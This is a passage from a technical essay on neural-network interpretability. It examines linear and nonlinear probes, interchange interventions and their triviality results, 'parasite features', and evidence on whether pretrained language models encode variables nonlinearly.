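| 1 | The original direction | The variable is linear along the expected direction |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The variable is linear, but along another direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The information is present, but no linear probe tried can read it |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The network converts the variable later, fetches it, or holds it only elsewhere |
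| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The variable can be worked out, but perhaps not from this network's activations |

Level 1 matters whenever a researcher borrows a direction from another layer, dataset or version of a model. At layer 9 of DINOv2, the original direction's failure could have meant only that the direction had changed. The new linear probe made that explanation unlikely, and the nonlinear probe then showed that the information was still there.

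This order leaves out a step: between levels 2 and 3, the researcher should also try a different label. In Othello-GPT, a new linear probe succeeded once the label changed from color to ownership. Level 3 also contains many kinds of probe, so a researcher who tries only one could move on to other layers too soon. This would have happened on the small GRUs to anyone who tried just an MLP, because only the step-by-step probe succeeded.

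### Readable in one layer, important in another

All five levels concern reading a variable, so none of them shows where a network uses it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared reading and use in models trained on both images and text. They gave the models text-only spatial questions, such as whether a list of moves leads back to the starting point, and control questions about the value of logical expressions. They then found the direction between a model's average text and average image representations, and removed each activation's component along it.

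In Chameleon-7B, removing this direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 points and raised it on the logic task by 5.6. Removing it at layer 20 changed navigation accuracy by only 0.8 points. But a linear probe trained on the full activation vector to tell the two tasks apart scored 1.000 at all 32 layers, largely because the tasks use different words.

A probe restricted to the removed direction gave a better but still vague hint. It scored 1.000 at layer 5, but it also averaged 0.98 across layers 7 to 15 and 0.68 in the second half of the network. Probes on random directions did nearly as well in the first 16 layers. Zhang and colleagues also avoided the vocabulary problem by training probes on the navigation questions alone. At layer 5, these probes classified whether a path ended ahead of or behind its starting point with a balanced accuracy of 0.81, so the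 vector contained some spatial information.

A variable can stay readable long after the network has finished using it, because each transformer layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. A researcher who searched only the second half of Chameleon-7B could therefore decode a variable well but see interventions on it fail simply because they came too late. The same may have happened in the bracket networks.

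The results for BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating images, were less clear. For the understanding route, a probe on the corresponding direction did best in layers 25 to 27, at 0.70 to 0.74. Removing that direction from layers 21 to 27 didn't hurt the spatial tasks more than the controls. Removing 16 dimensions lowered scores by 32.3 points on the controls, but only 19.7 on the spatial tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spatial information is entangled with information the model needs for everything else. The code could also be nonlinear, since they used only linear interventions, which they acknowledge could miss nonlinear mechanisms.

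Whole-vector patches avoid this limitation. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) applied patches to three vision-language models whose middle layers contained answers that the models didn't give. Patching those layers didn't change any model's output. The only causal effect came from one attention head at layer 20 of InternVL3. A nonlinear encoding can't explain why the layer patches failed, because the patches copied the whole vector.

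### What layer profiles can't show

A linear score can also rise simply because the later layer computes the variable. Suppose the layer in the earlier example, which stores a and b in separate coordinates, is followed by one that computes whether they differ. A linear probe's score for the comparison then rises from 75% to 100%. A nonlinear probe scores 100% at both layers, and patching the earlier vector changes the later probe's output. Every test in this section gives the result expected of a nonlinear code, even though the earlier layer only stores a and b, which the network hasn't compared yet. Similarly, we wouldn't call a photograph's pixels the network's code for birds just because they determine whether the photograph shows one.

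A dip is therefore more informative than a rise. If linear probes can read a variable at layers 4 and 8 but not at layer 6, the network had already computed it before layer 6. This happened in DINOv2, where the erasure caused the dip. In an ordinary network, the researcher would still have to rule out that the network fetched the variable from elsewhere or recomputed it from other variables after layer 6, or that the layer 6 probe was badly trained.

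The absence of a later rise isn't good evidence against a nonlinear code, because a network can use a variable without ever making it linear at the points where researchers normally look. The MLP inside a transformer layer has its own hidden neurons, which could convert a code and use the result before the layer writes its output. Researchers can also miss the conversion because of when it happens. In the toy version of the GRUs' magnitude code, for example, the fifth token becomes the largest part of the state only after the network has produced the first four.

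## Does a successful nonlinear intervention settle the matter?

A successful nonlinear intervention doesn't by itself show that the network encodes the variable nonlinearly. Suppose every linear swap of a variable has failed, and a researcher then trains a nonlinear alignment map, swaps some of the new coordinates, and gets an IIA close to 100%. The swap changed the network's output, which no probe can do, but a flexible map can do some of the computing itself, just as a flexible probe can. In Othello-GPT, an edit through a nonlinear probe worked even though the network stored the relevant variable linearly. A flexible enough map can even succeed when the network doesn't have the variable at all.

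The edit has the same form as in DAS, with the map φ in place of the rotation:

h′ = φ⁻¹[(I − Π)φ(h_b) + Πφ(h_s)],

Π again keeps only the swapped coordinates, and the inverse φ⁻¹ turns the mixture back into an activation vector. If φ can be any invertible function, the result can be any of a very wide range of vectors.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Suppose a small network receives a whole number from 1 to 4 and outputs whether it is even. An absurd algorithm for the same task first checks whether the number is greater than 2, then gives the right answer if the check was correct and the wrong answer otherwise. In ordinary runs the check is always correct, so the algorithm and the network agree on all four inputs. But if we copy the result of the check from a run on 3 into a run on 1, that result is wrong for 1, so the algorithm answers "even".

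A nonlinear map can make the network do the same. Let φ map the activation vectors for the four inputs to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and let the first coordinate stand for the check. Copying that coordinate from input 3 into input 1 gives (3, 1). No input produces those coordinates, so φ⁻¹ can map them to any activation vector that isn't already taken, and we choose one for which the network outputs "even". Doing this for all 12 ordered pairs of different inputs makes every swap give the predicted output. This works even if the network never compares anything with 2, because the map amounts to a list of the right answers.

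The proof by Sutter and colleagues does this for any algorithm, in two steps. First, φ gives new coordinates to every activation vector that an input can produce, so that any single coordinate identifies the vector. The coordinate for a variable then determines its value, along with everything else about the input. Second, swapping coordinates between different inputs produces a mixture that identifies both the base and the source. This mixture therefore determines what the algorithm would output, and φ⁻¹ can map it to an activation vector that no input produces but that makes the network give that output. Repeating this layer by layer covers swaps at several layers at once.

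The theorem rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on | Every input can have its own value on every coordinate |
| Different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer | The map can tell which input produced a vector |
| At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it without a tie | φ⁻¹ always has a suitable vector to choose |
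| The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer | Each variable gets a coordinate, and the spare ones carry information forward |
| The network solves the task | The network and the algorithm agree when nothing is swapped |

Text satisfies the first assumption. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if it calculates with exact real numbers (which computers don't). The second assumption fails in some networks. In the earlier example of a layer that holds only a and "b and c", the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) produce the same activation vector, so no map, however flexible, can make every swap of "a and b" produce the correct output.

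The last assumption matters less than it seems to, because the output after a swap between different inputs depends on the choice of φ⁻¹ whether or not the network can do the task.

### Trained maps on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might never find it, and a map that only stores answers for known inputs wouldn't work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and tested them on new examples. They used reversible networks, in which each layer splits a vector in half and adds a function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same function undoes the step, so the map is invertible however many layers it has.

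The first experiments used the equality task from the original DAS experiments, which compares two pairs of symbols. The networks had three layers of 16 neurons and were over 99% accurate. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show which layers held accessible information about whether the symbols in each pair were equal. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was almost perfect in all three layers, so this difference disappeared. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

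No map worked for the hypothesis that a variable holds the identity of the first symbol, and IIA stayed near 50%. The activations did contain this information, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activation vectors. A map trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those swaps, but one trained on the full 1.28 million never exceeded 55%, even on its training data. The map was probably too small for such a complicated function. A nonlinear search, like a linear one, can fail because of the limits of the search method.

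In the most telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would use. Each input had six symbols, and the answer was "true" if the third and fourth matched and at least one of the other two pairs, first and second or fifth and sixth, also matched. Algorithm A checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns "true" if either check succeeds. Algorithm B checks whether the middle pair matches and, separately, whether the first or last pair matches, then returns "true" if both checks succeed. They trained one network to hold A's variables in particular neurons of its second layer, and another to hold B's. The table gives approximate IIAs from that layer on.

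| Network built for | Map | IIA for the right algorithm | IIA for the wrong algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A | Nonlinear | 1.00 | Almost 1.00 |
| B | Linear | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| B | Nonlinear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network held each of its variables in a separate group of neurons. A researcher who started with the wrong algorithm would have looked for different variables, seen linear swaps mostly fail and nonlinear swaps succeed, and probably reported a nonlinear encoding.

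The language-model experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The hypothesized variable was whether the giver is named first or second, so swapping it should change the answer from one name to the other. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters, swapping half the coordinates in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, though less accurately than with their untrained versions.

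These maps were hard to train. For the untrained 31M model, the map's loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, so a researcher who stopped before the drop would have reported a failure. In one of five other training runs of the 410M model, the model learned the task but the nonlinear map failed, which the researchers attributed to poor training of the map.

### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

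The theorem doesn't apply if the search is restricted to linear maps, but the problem remains. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear swap can connect a direction that detects one thing to a direction that controls another, and calls the result a parasite feature.

Their main example is a rule that English doesn't have, in which the subject's gender determines the verb's number. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Suppose we add one neuron to a language model that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. It has no connections to later layers, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose also that another direction controls the verb's number, and a positive activation along it makes the verb plural. Both subjects are singular, so let both have an activation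 of −0.5 along it. The vectors are then (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman".

Now swap the single direction halfway between these two axes, which ordinary DAS is free to choose.

| Base | Source | Edited vector | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| man (−1, −0.5) | woman (1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | are |
| woman (1, −0.5) | man (−1, −0.5) | (0, −1.5) | is |

Both results match the invented rule, although the gender neuron affects nothing in the model. The swap reads the difference in gender and writes part of it onto the direction that controls the verb.

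This rotation moves the verb coordinate by half the difference in gender, and no rotation can do more if the two directions are perpendicular. If both subjects had −3 on the verb coordinate instead of −0.5, the swap would fail. A general invertible linear map removes this limit. It gives

h′ = h_b + [r·(h_s − h_b)]w,

where r is the direction it reads, w is the direction it writes, and r·w = 1. For a rotation, r and w are the same. For a general map they can differ, so it can amplify the signal by any factor k.

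Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove when this works. Along the detecting direction, suppose the two classes lie at least D from zero on opposite sides, and members of the same class differ by at most s. Along the steering direction, suppose the output is settled beyond t on either side, and the ordinary activations lie within M of zero and at least g from either threshold. A swap between classes has to move the activation by more than M + t, so k must exceed (M + t)/2D. A swap within a class has to move it by less than g, so k must be below g/s. A suitable k exists whenever

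g/s > (M + t)/2D.

This condition requires only that the classes be tight and well separated and that some direction steer the output. It can hold even if the network doesn't connect the two directions.

The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models, using a map with only three more parameters than a rotation. It rotates the activation vector and then stretches the plane of the first two new coordinates. On the invented agreement rule, this map had a strong effect in many layers of Pythia-1B, stronger than a rotation's. In Qwen2-1.5B, it multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17 in its best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations alone multiplied the odds by about 12, which raises the possibility that standard DAS finds parasites too. These are changes in relative odds, so the predicted verb form didn't necessarily become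 the more likely one.

The second task was more realistic. Llama 3.1 8B answers two-digit addition problems with over 99% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 is 91, with a carry. Replacing the carry with the value from 18 + 11, which has none, should change the answer to 81. Rotations couldn't do this reliably, but the slightly more general linear map could. Trying such a map is sensible after a search over rotations fails, and a researcher who saw it succeed here might well have announced that they had found Llama's carry variable.

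Sutter, Yao and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a successful nonlinear intervention settles the matter. The first is that the map could just as easily make the carry control an arbitrary change. When they trained it to add or subtract some number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number, even though nobody thinks that Llama adds 7, for example, when the ones digits carry.

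They also removed the plane that the map had found, which lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. They then moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded how the answers changed. Activations for problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed when activations moved along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs.

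The case against the carry variable is good but less clear than in the gender example. Carrying changes a sum by ten, so the two directions are conceptually related, and the researchers have no exact definition of when directions are independent inside a network. They also acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated for the missing plane. Finding a parasite doesn't mean the real variable is absent, since Llama may still encode the carry nonlinearly.

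In an earlier dispute over a similar effect, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a subspace swap can mislead by combining a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using them isn't proof of an error. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that point but object to joining two directions that the network doesn't connect, even if it uses each of them for something else.

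### What makes a mapping explanatory?

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks were useful. On an early account, a physical system implements an algorithm if some mapping matches the system's changes of state to the algorithm's. Critics responded with "triviality arguments" that if we can choose the mapping freely, far too many systems implement far too many algorithms. David Chalmers proposed a stricter test, in which the causal relations among the system's parts must match those in the computation. This match must hold for what would happen under other conditions as well as for what does happen.

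*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines the causal requirement exactly. Suppose we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if we always get the same result by translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that the triviality problem remains even under this stricter test, because an unrestricted map can also get the counterfactuals right, at least when the intervention swaps activations between real inputs.

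A small example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how hard it can be to say which mappings are legitimate. A system receives four inputs, each 0 or 1. It computes d₁, whether the first two are equal, and d₂, the answer to the equality task, which it copies to the output. We can translate the system by keeping d₁ and replacing d₂ with whether d₁ and d₂ are equal. This new variable is whether the last two inputs are equal, so the translated system is the familiar algorithm that computes both equalities and compares them.

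Swapping the second equality in the new coordinates is a simple nonlinear intervention, and it always gives the predicted output. Copying d₂ works only when the base and the source have the same d₁, and no other linear swap works in every case. It still isn't clear whether the system "has" the second equality or just the two numbers we can work it out from.

Geiger, Harding and Icard favor keeping causal abstraction. They point out that what a part of a system represents depends on the algorithm it helps to carry out, so looser rules for mappings allow too many claims about representation. They argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach these questions. By that standard, the list of answers for the numbers 1 to 4 is a poor explanation because it gives no answer for a fifth input. An alignment that correctly predicts the results of swaps that weren't used to build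 it is more informative, although how informative depends heavily on what it has to predict.

### Which checks help?

The theorem works because we can choose φ after finding out what each swap should produce. A researcher who writes down the map in advance can't do this. In the four-value example, the map splits z into its sign and its magnitude, and only the direction of z is left to choose. If that direction comes from a probe, and not from training on the outputs of swaps, it's hard to see how the edit could succeed unless the network uses the magnitude. The edit for the small GRUs had more adjustable parameters, so it needed a comparison with networks that have a known linear code. Fixing the map in advance also requires the researcher to guess the form of the code, so a failed edit may only mean that the guess was wrong.

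A researcher without a specific guess can still run the flexible map on cases where it should fail. An IIA of 100% on a trained Pythia model isn't evidence that the model encodes the variable if the same map scores 100% on an untrained one. Trained models that can't do the task are a useful second baseline because they have learned ordinary language, but they might compute the variable and fail to use it.

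Neither baseline is likely to catch a map that succeeds by joining unrelated directions. The gender swap needs a direction that controls the verb's number, and an untrained network probably doesn't have a clean one, so such a map could fail on the untrained network and succeed on the trained one. Testing a false rule on the same trained network addresses this problem. The false rules, that gender controls the verb or that a carry adds 7, play the same role as random labels in a probe's control task. If a map does as well with a false rule as with the plausible one, its success is weak evidence that the network follows the plausible rule.

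Testing on new inputs can show whether a map has memorized its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map for Pythia-410M on one set of names and tested it on another, it no longer worked on the untrained model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear map still did reasonably well. This is probably the best evidence in their paper that the map was finding something the model had learned in training.

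But testing a map on new inputs isn't enough. In the equality task, the symbols were random vectors, so practically every test input was new, and the maps still exceeded 80% on untrained networks. They must have learned something general, presumably how to compute part of the answer themselves. A map that imposes its own rule on a trained model can generalize too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make Llama's judgment of a review depend on whether it was about food or entertainment, instead of on its adjectives. On nouns and adjectives the map had never seen, the swap still multiplied the odds of the predicted judgment by about 37.

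A test on kinds of swap not used in training is harder to pass. For the equality task, a third of the training swaps replaced the first equality, a third the second, and a third both. A researcher could instead train only on single swaps and test on double ones. A researcher could also check consequences that the training never rewarded. If a map has found the subject's gender, swapping it should also change a later "he" to "she". In the worked example above, the swap leaves the gender neuron at 0, halfway between the values for "he" and "she".

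Plotting IIA against the complexity of the map also helps. For Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's own performance, which began to improve around step 3,000. So training made the variable accessible to simpler maps. Sutter and colleagues admit that this inclines them to favor a linear encoding here, but they can't justify that formally, because there is no agreed way to weigh extra accuracy against extra complexity. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may have learned some of the task.

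The same kind of plot might show a variable becoming nonlinear during training. In ordinary networks trained on the six-symbol task, the linear IIA for algorithm A rose and then fell in the last two layers, while nonlinear maps stayed almost perfect. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the networks began with a simple code and moved to a nonlinear one. The nonlinear maps' success adds little support for this, because those maps also do well on untrained networks. Complexity curves don't rule out parasites either, since three extra numbers were enough to turn failure into success for the carry variable.

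An edit can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use, so the researcher has to check which route the edited signal follows. Two ways to do this are removing the subspace and mapping the outputs across it, as in the addition experiment. A third is to record the later layers after a swap and compare them with ordinary runs in which the variable has the new value. If the usual neurons and attention heads don't respond, the swap has reached the output some other way.

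When the base and the source differ only in the variable, a quicker test is to compare copying one direction with copying the whole activation vector. Copying the whole vector from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" should leave the verb as "is", because both subjects are singular. If copying one direction changes the verb and copying the whole vector doesn't, the one-direction swap has created a signal that the source never contained. Addition problems don't allow this test, because two sums can't differ in the carry without also differing in their digits.

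## Do pretrained language models contain variables that linear searches miss?

In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody knew of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly. They didn't count the weekday circle, which they treat as a linear feature with more than one dimension. The best-documented nonlinear codes come from small recurrent networks, a classifier that BlueDot built for a puzzle, and an image model that researchers trained under an erasure.

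To overturn that statement, a study would have to show that a pretrained model uses a variable and that no linear subspace lets researchers both read it and change it separately from other variables. Most of the evidence since then is about steering and does not show this, because a model can store a variable linearly even if moving its activations in a straight line is a poor way to change that variable.

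### Two older candidates

Lee and colleagues describe research on how models store facts, such as the capital of a country or the chief executive of a company. The researchers looked for one linear map that would turn any country's vector at a middle layer into the last-layer vector for its capital:

h_capital = W h_country + b.

Such a map works well for capitals but not for chief executives, although the models have learned both relations. A 2025 study of two open language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, linked the difference to the training text. Linear maps tended to work only for pairs that often appear together in that text.

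The linear search misses the names of chief executives, even though the model can produce them. The company's vector at that layer may encode the name nonlinearly, or it may encode only the company's identity, which later layers use to retrieve the name. Patching the whole vector can't distinguish these explanations, because it copies the company's identity and so would change the answer either way. A better test is to train a nonlinear probe on some companies and test it on others, since it could reliably name the new companies' chief executives only if the vectors contained those names.

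The other candidate is grammatical structure. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that a well-known syntax probe needs a quadratic geometry. The probe multiplies two words' vectors by the same matrix B and uses the squared distance between the results, ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖², to predict how far apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. Lee and colleagues call the same probe linear because the part it learns, B, is a linear map. Both descriptions are accurate. However, a probe result doesn't show that the model uses these distances.

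### Curved paths between answers

In their weekday experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved paths through Llama 3.1 8B's activations. They ran similar experiments with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. To measure how natural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. At each step, they calculated the distance −log Σ √(p_i q_i) between the steered output p and the nearest point q on that curve. This distance is zero when p and q are identical. The table gives the total over each path, so lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

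| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backward, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the fitted activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The agreement was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for a straight line.

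This is good evidence that the curved arrangement of the activations affects the model's behavior, but not that a linear search would miss the variable. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace, so swapping that subspace should transfer the answer, though it might transfer other information too. The variable was also the answer itself, at layer 28 of 32. They list intermediate variables, which the model would compute on the way to an answer, as future work.

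One of their experiments is more relevant to the question because it involves two variables. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model the words visited on a long random walk, so that it could learn which words were neighbors. The activations formed a curved sheet shaped roughly like half a sphere. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row and hardly affected the column, while moving in a straight line made the output jump between squares. But they didn't test whether swapping activations within a linear subspace could change the row. Such a subspace could still exist, because if the sheet is a dome above a flat grid, row and column could each have their own straight direction, with only the height depending on both.

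### Curved steering of traits

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved shifts of activations in two small language models. For the straight shift, they added the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as power-seeking and other answers. For the curved shift, they represented each activation vector by squares, cubes and products of its entries, moved it in a straight line in that larger space, and converted the result approximately back to an activation vector.

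The first four rows below show the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the trait. The other four show the rise in a score out of 100 assigned by another language model.

| Trait | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Llama-3.2-1B: straight | Llama-3.2-1B: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
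| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humor | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

The curved shift did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but in only three of the eight tone comparisons, with one tie. The most striking result, for accepting correction in Phi-3.5-mini, might suggest a nonlinear variable, but Raval and colleagues didn't test whether a linear probe could read it, and they had chosen layers where the classes were easy to separate. They also tried only one straight direction per trait, the difference between two averages, which isn't always the direction that changes the output.

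Their separate evidence for curvature is weaker than it looks. They trained an autoencoder to compress the activations into a small space, then compared distances that follow the activations' shape with straight-line distances in the compressed space. They interpret ratios far from 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. However, a linear decoder that stretched every distance threefold would give a ratio of 3, and one that stretched some directions more than others would give a range of ratios.

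Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, claims to have found a nonlinear feature in two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, Kim didn't test whether linear probes could decode the feature or whether the same search would succeed on an untrained network.

### Detecting an injected thought

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a clearer departure from linearity. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the activations of Google's Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model detected some of the 500 concepts often and others rarely or never, and it gave no false alarms with this prompt.

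Suppose a single linear direction w determined the answer, so that the model output "yes" whenever w·v exceeded a threshold t, where v is the injected vector. The threshold can't be negative, or the model would output "yes" when v is zero. Now take the vectors a and b for two concepts, and inject a − b and b − a separately. Since w·(a − b) = −w·(b − a), at most one of these two dot products can exceed t.

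Both triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model often detected, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs that it seldom detected. A single direction still affected detection. For the often-detected concepts, replacing only the part of each vector along the direction that best separated the two groups' averages reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the rest of each vector instead reduced it to 44.4%.

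They traced the effect to features in later layers that promote the answer "no". The most important one, in layer 45, is most active when nothing has been injected and becomes less active as the injection grows in either direction, so it responds to the injection's size but not its sign. Resetting the top features of this kind to their normal values lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

This resembles variable B in the four-value example, but the nonlinearity is in the computation after layer 37. The researchers inserted the vector at that layer, and the model detects something unusual several layers later. By layer 45, the result affects features that a researcher can change by adding a fixed direction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports a similar distinction for instructions. The combined effect of patching two layers wasn't the sum of their separate effects, which shows that later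 processing is nonlinear but not that either layer encodes instructions nonlinearly.

These candidates therefore don't refute the August 2025 statement. But the two-way test could help find better candidates, because it needs no nonlinear probe. If opposite shifts along the same direction have the same effect on the output, a single threshold on a linear score can't explain that effect.

### Grammar in 25 models

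The evidence for linear codes has also grown. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, averaged the last-layer vectors of each group, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They then tested the probe on 67 sets of sentences, each with its own kind of contrast, such as "These dogs like to jump" against "These dogs likes to jump".

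A probe counted as successful if it beat probes with shuffled labels by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. The probe succeeded on nine of the 67 sets in Pythia-14M, the smallest model, and on 63 in Qwen3-14B, the largest. It generally succeeded more often in larger models.

A probe might detect improbable sentences rather than ungrammatical ones, so Li and Kim also trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. The study shows that the models' vectors separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but Li and Kim ran no interventions to test whether later computation depends on that separation.

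All 25 models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one more often than chance. In some small models, comparing these probabilities identified the grammatical sentence much more reliably than the probe did, by up to 13.4 points. In the large models, the probe was often better, by up to 6.9 points.

A nonlinear code could explain the gap in small models, but so could the test's limits. It used one direction for every kind of error, and only the last layer at the final punctuation mark. In a second experiment, probes did 6.6 points better on average at that position when they were trained and tested on the same kind of error. At the word where the sentence goes wrong, the advantage was 14.0 points. The missed contrasts may therefore have linear codes of their own, or be easier to read at another position.

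### Why training might favor linear codes

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to expect linear codes. Networks compute many weighted sums, which can easily use information stored along a direction. Transformers also rescale their activation vectors repeatedly, which should discourage codes that depend on magnitude. But rescaling a whole vector leaves the relative sizes of its parts unchanged, and a magnitude code could use those. The paper still calls the claim that all features are linear "almost certainly false" for these models.

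Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, treat linearity as a matter of degree. They compare the direction for a concept in two contexts, such as the direction from circles to squares among red shapes and among blue ones. The cosine similarity α is 1 if the directions match and −1 if they are opposite, as with disc color on black's and white's turns in Othello-GPT. For a simple two-layer linear network, they prove that training ends with

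α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x measures how much the combination of shape and color matters relative to shape alone in the inputs, and ν_y measures the same for the targets. If the targets depend on shape and color only separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1. With ν_x = 0.4 and ν_y = 0.1, α is about 0.67, so a probe trained on red shapes would usually work worse on blue ones.

Real networks seldom reach 1. Yang and colleagues also found evidence in Gemma 4, a recent open model, that the nonlinear functions inside layers weaken the alignment. Their theory suggests that many variables may be mostly linear, with a smaller part that depends on context. An ordinary linear search would usually find such variables.

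### The selection problem

We can't estimate how common nonlinear variables are by counting published examples, because most searches can find only linear ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard list linear findings on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and syntax, and note that all of this work assumes that a linear transformation will reveal the variable if the model has it. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 38 papers use the linear representation hypothesis to justify a method, 11 give examples that support it and six give counterexamples. In November 2026, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* still cited intervention studies as empirical evidence for the hypothesis.

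Suppose a model has 1,000 variables, and researchers search for all of them with a method that finds 80% of the linear variables and none of the nonlinear ones.

| | If 20 are nonlinear | If 400 are nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Linear variables found | 784 | 480 |
| Nonlinear variables found | 0 | 0 |
| Failed searches | 216 | 520 |

Linear searches find only linear variables, whether or not the model also contains nonlinear ones. The two cases differ only in the searches that fail, and researchers rarely publish those. Even a complete record of failures would be hard to interpret without knowing how often the method misses linear variables.

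The counterexamples are also a selected sample. BlueDot's classifier and the image model have nonlinear codes because of how researchers built or trained them, and the small recurrent networks were trained on a task that suited a magnitude code. These cases show that networks can learn such codes, but we can't use them to estimate how often large language models do.

This problem affects Li and Kim's study less because other researchers had already assembled the 67 sets and Li and Kim counted the failures. Their study is therefore one of the few with a meaningful success rate, although the rate applies to only one kind of variable.

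### How common could missed variables be?

The best argument that linear codes dominate is that a large model doesn't need nonlinear codes to save space. Garg and colleagues show that a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, even if linear probes must be able to read them all, provided that few are active at once. In the recurrent networks, the linear search failed at the smallest sizes and succeeded at the largest. In the comparison of probes across 25 language models, nonlinear probes had little advantage over linear ones, and the weekday circle fits in a plane that DAS can swap.

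Variables are also easier to read linearly from a wider layer. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through fixed random functions and then through an untrained network. With about 100 features, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. Yet the two numbers explained only about 20% of the variation in the features, compared with over 99% in a network trained to organize its activations around them. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that a successful linear probe is weak evidence of a linear code. The result also suggests that linear probes will rarely miss a variable in a wide layer, at least if the layer encodes only a few variables. A language model's layers encode many more, so it is unclear how far this applies to them.

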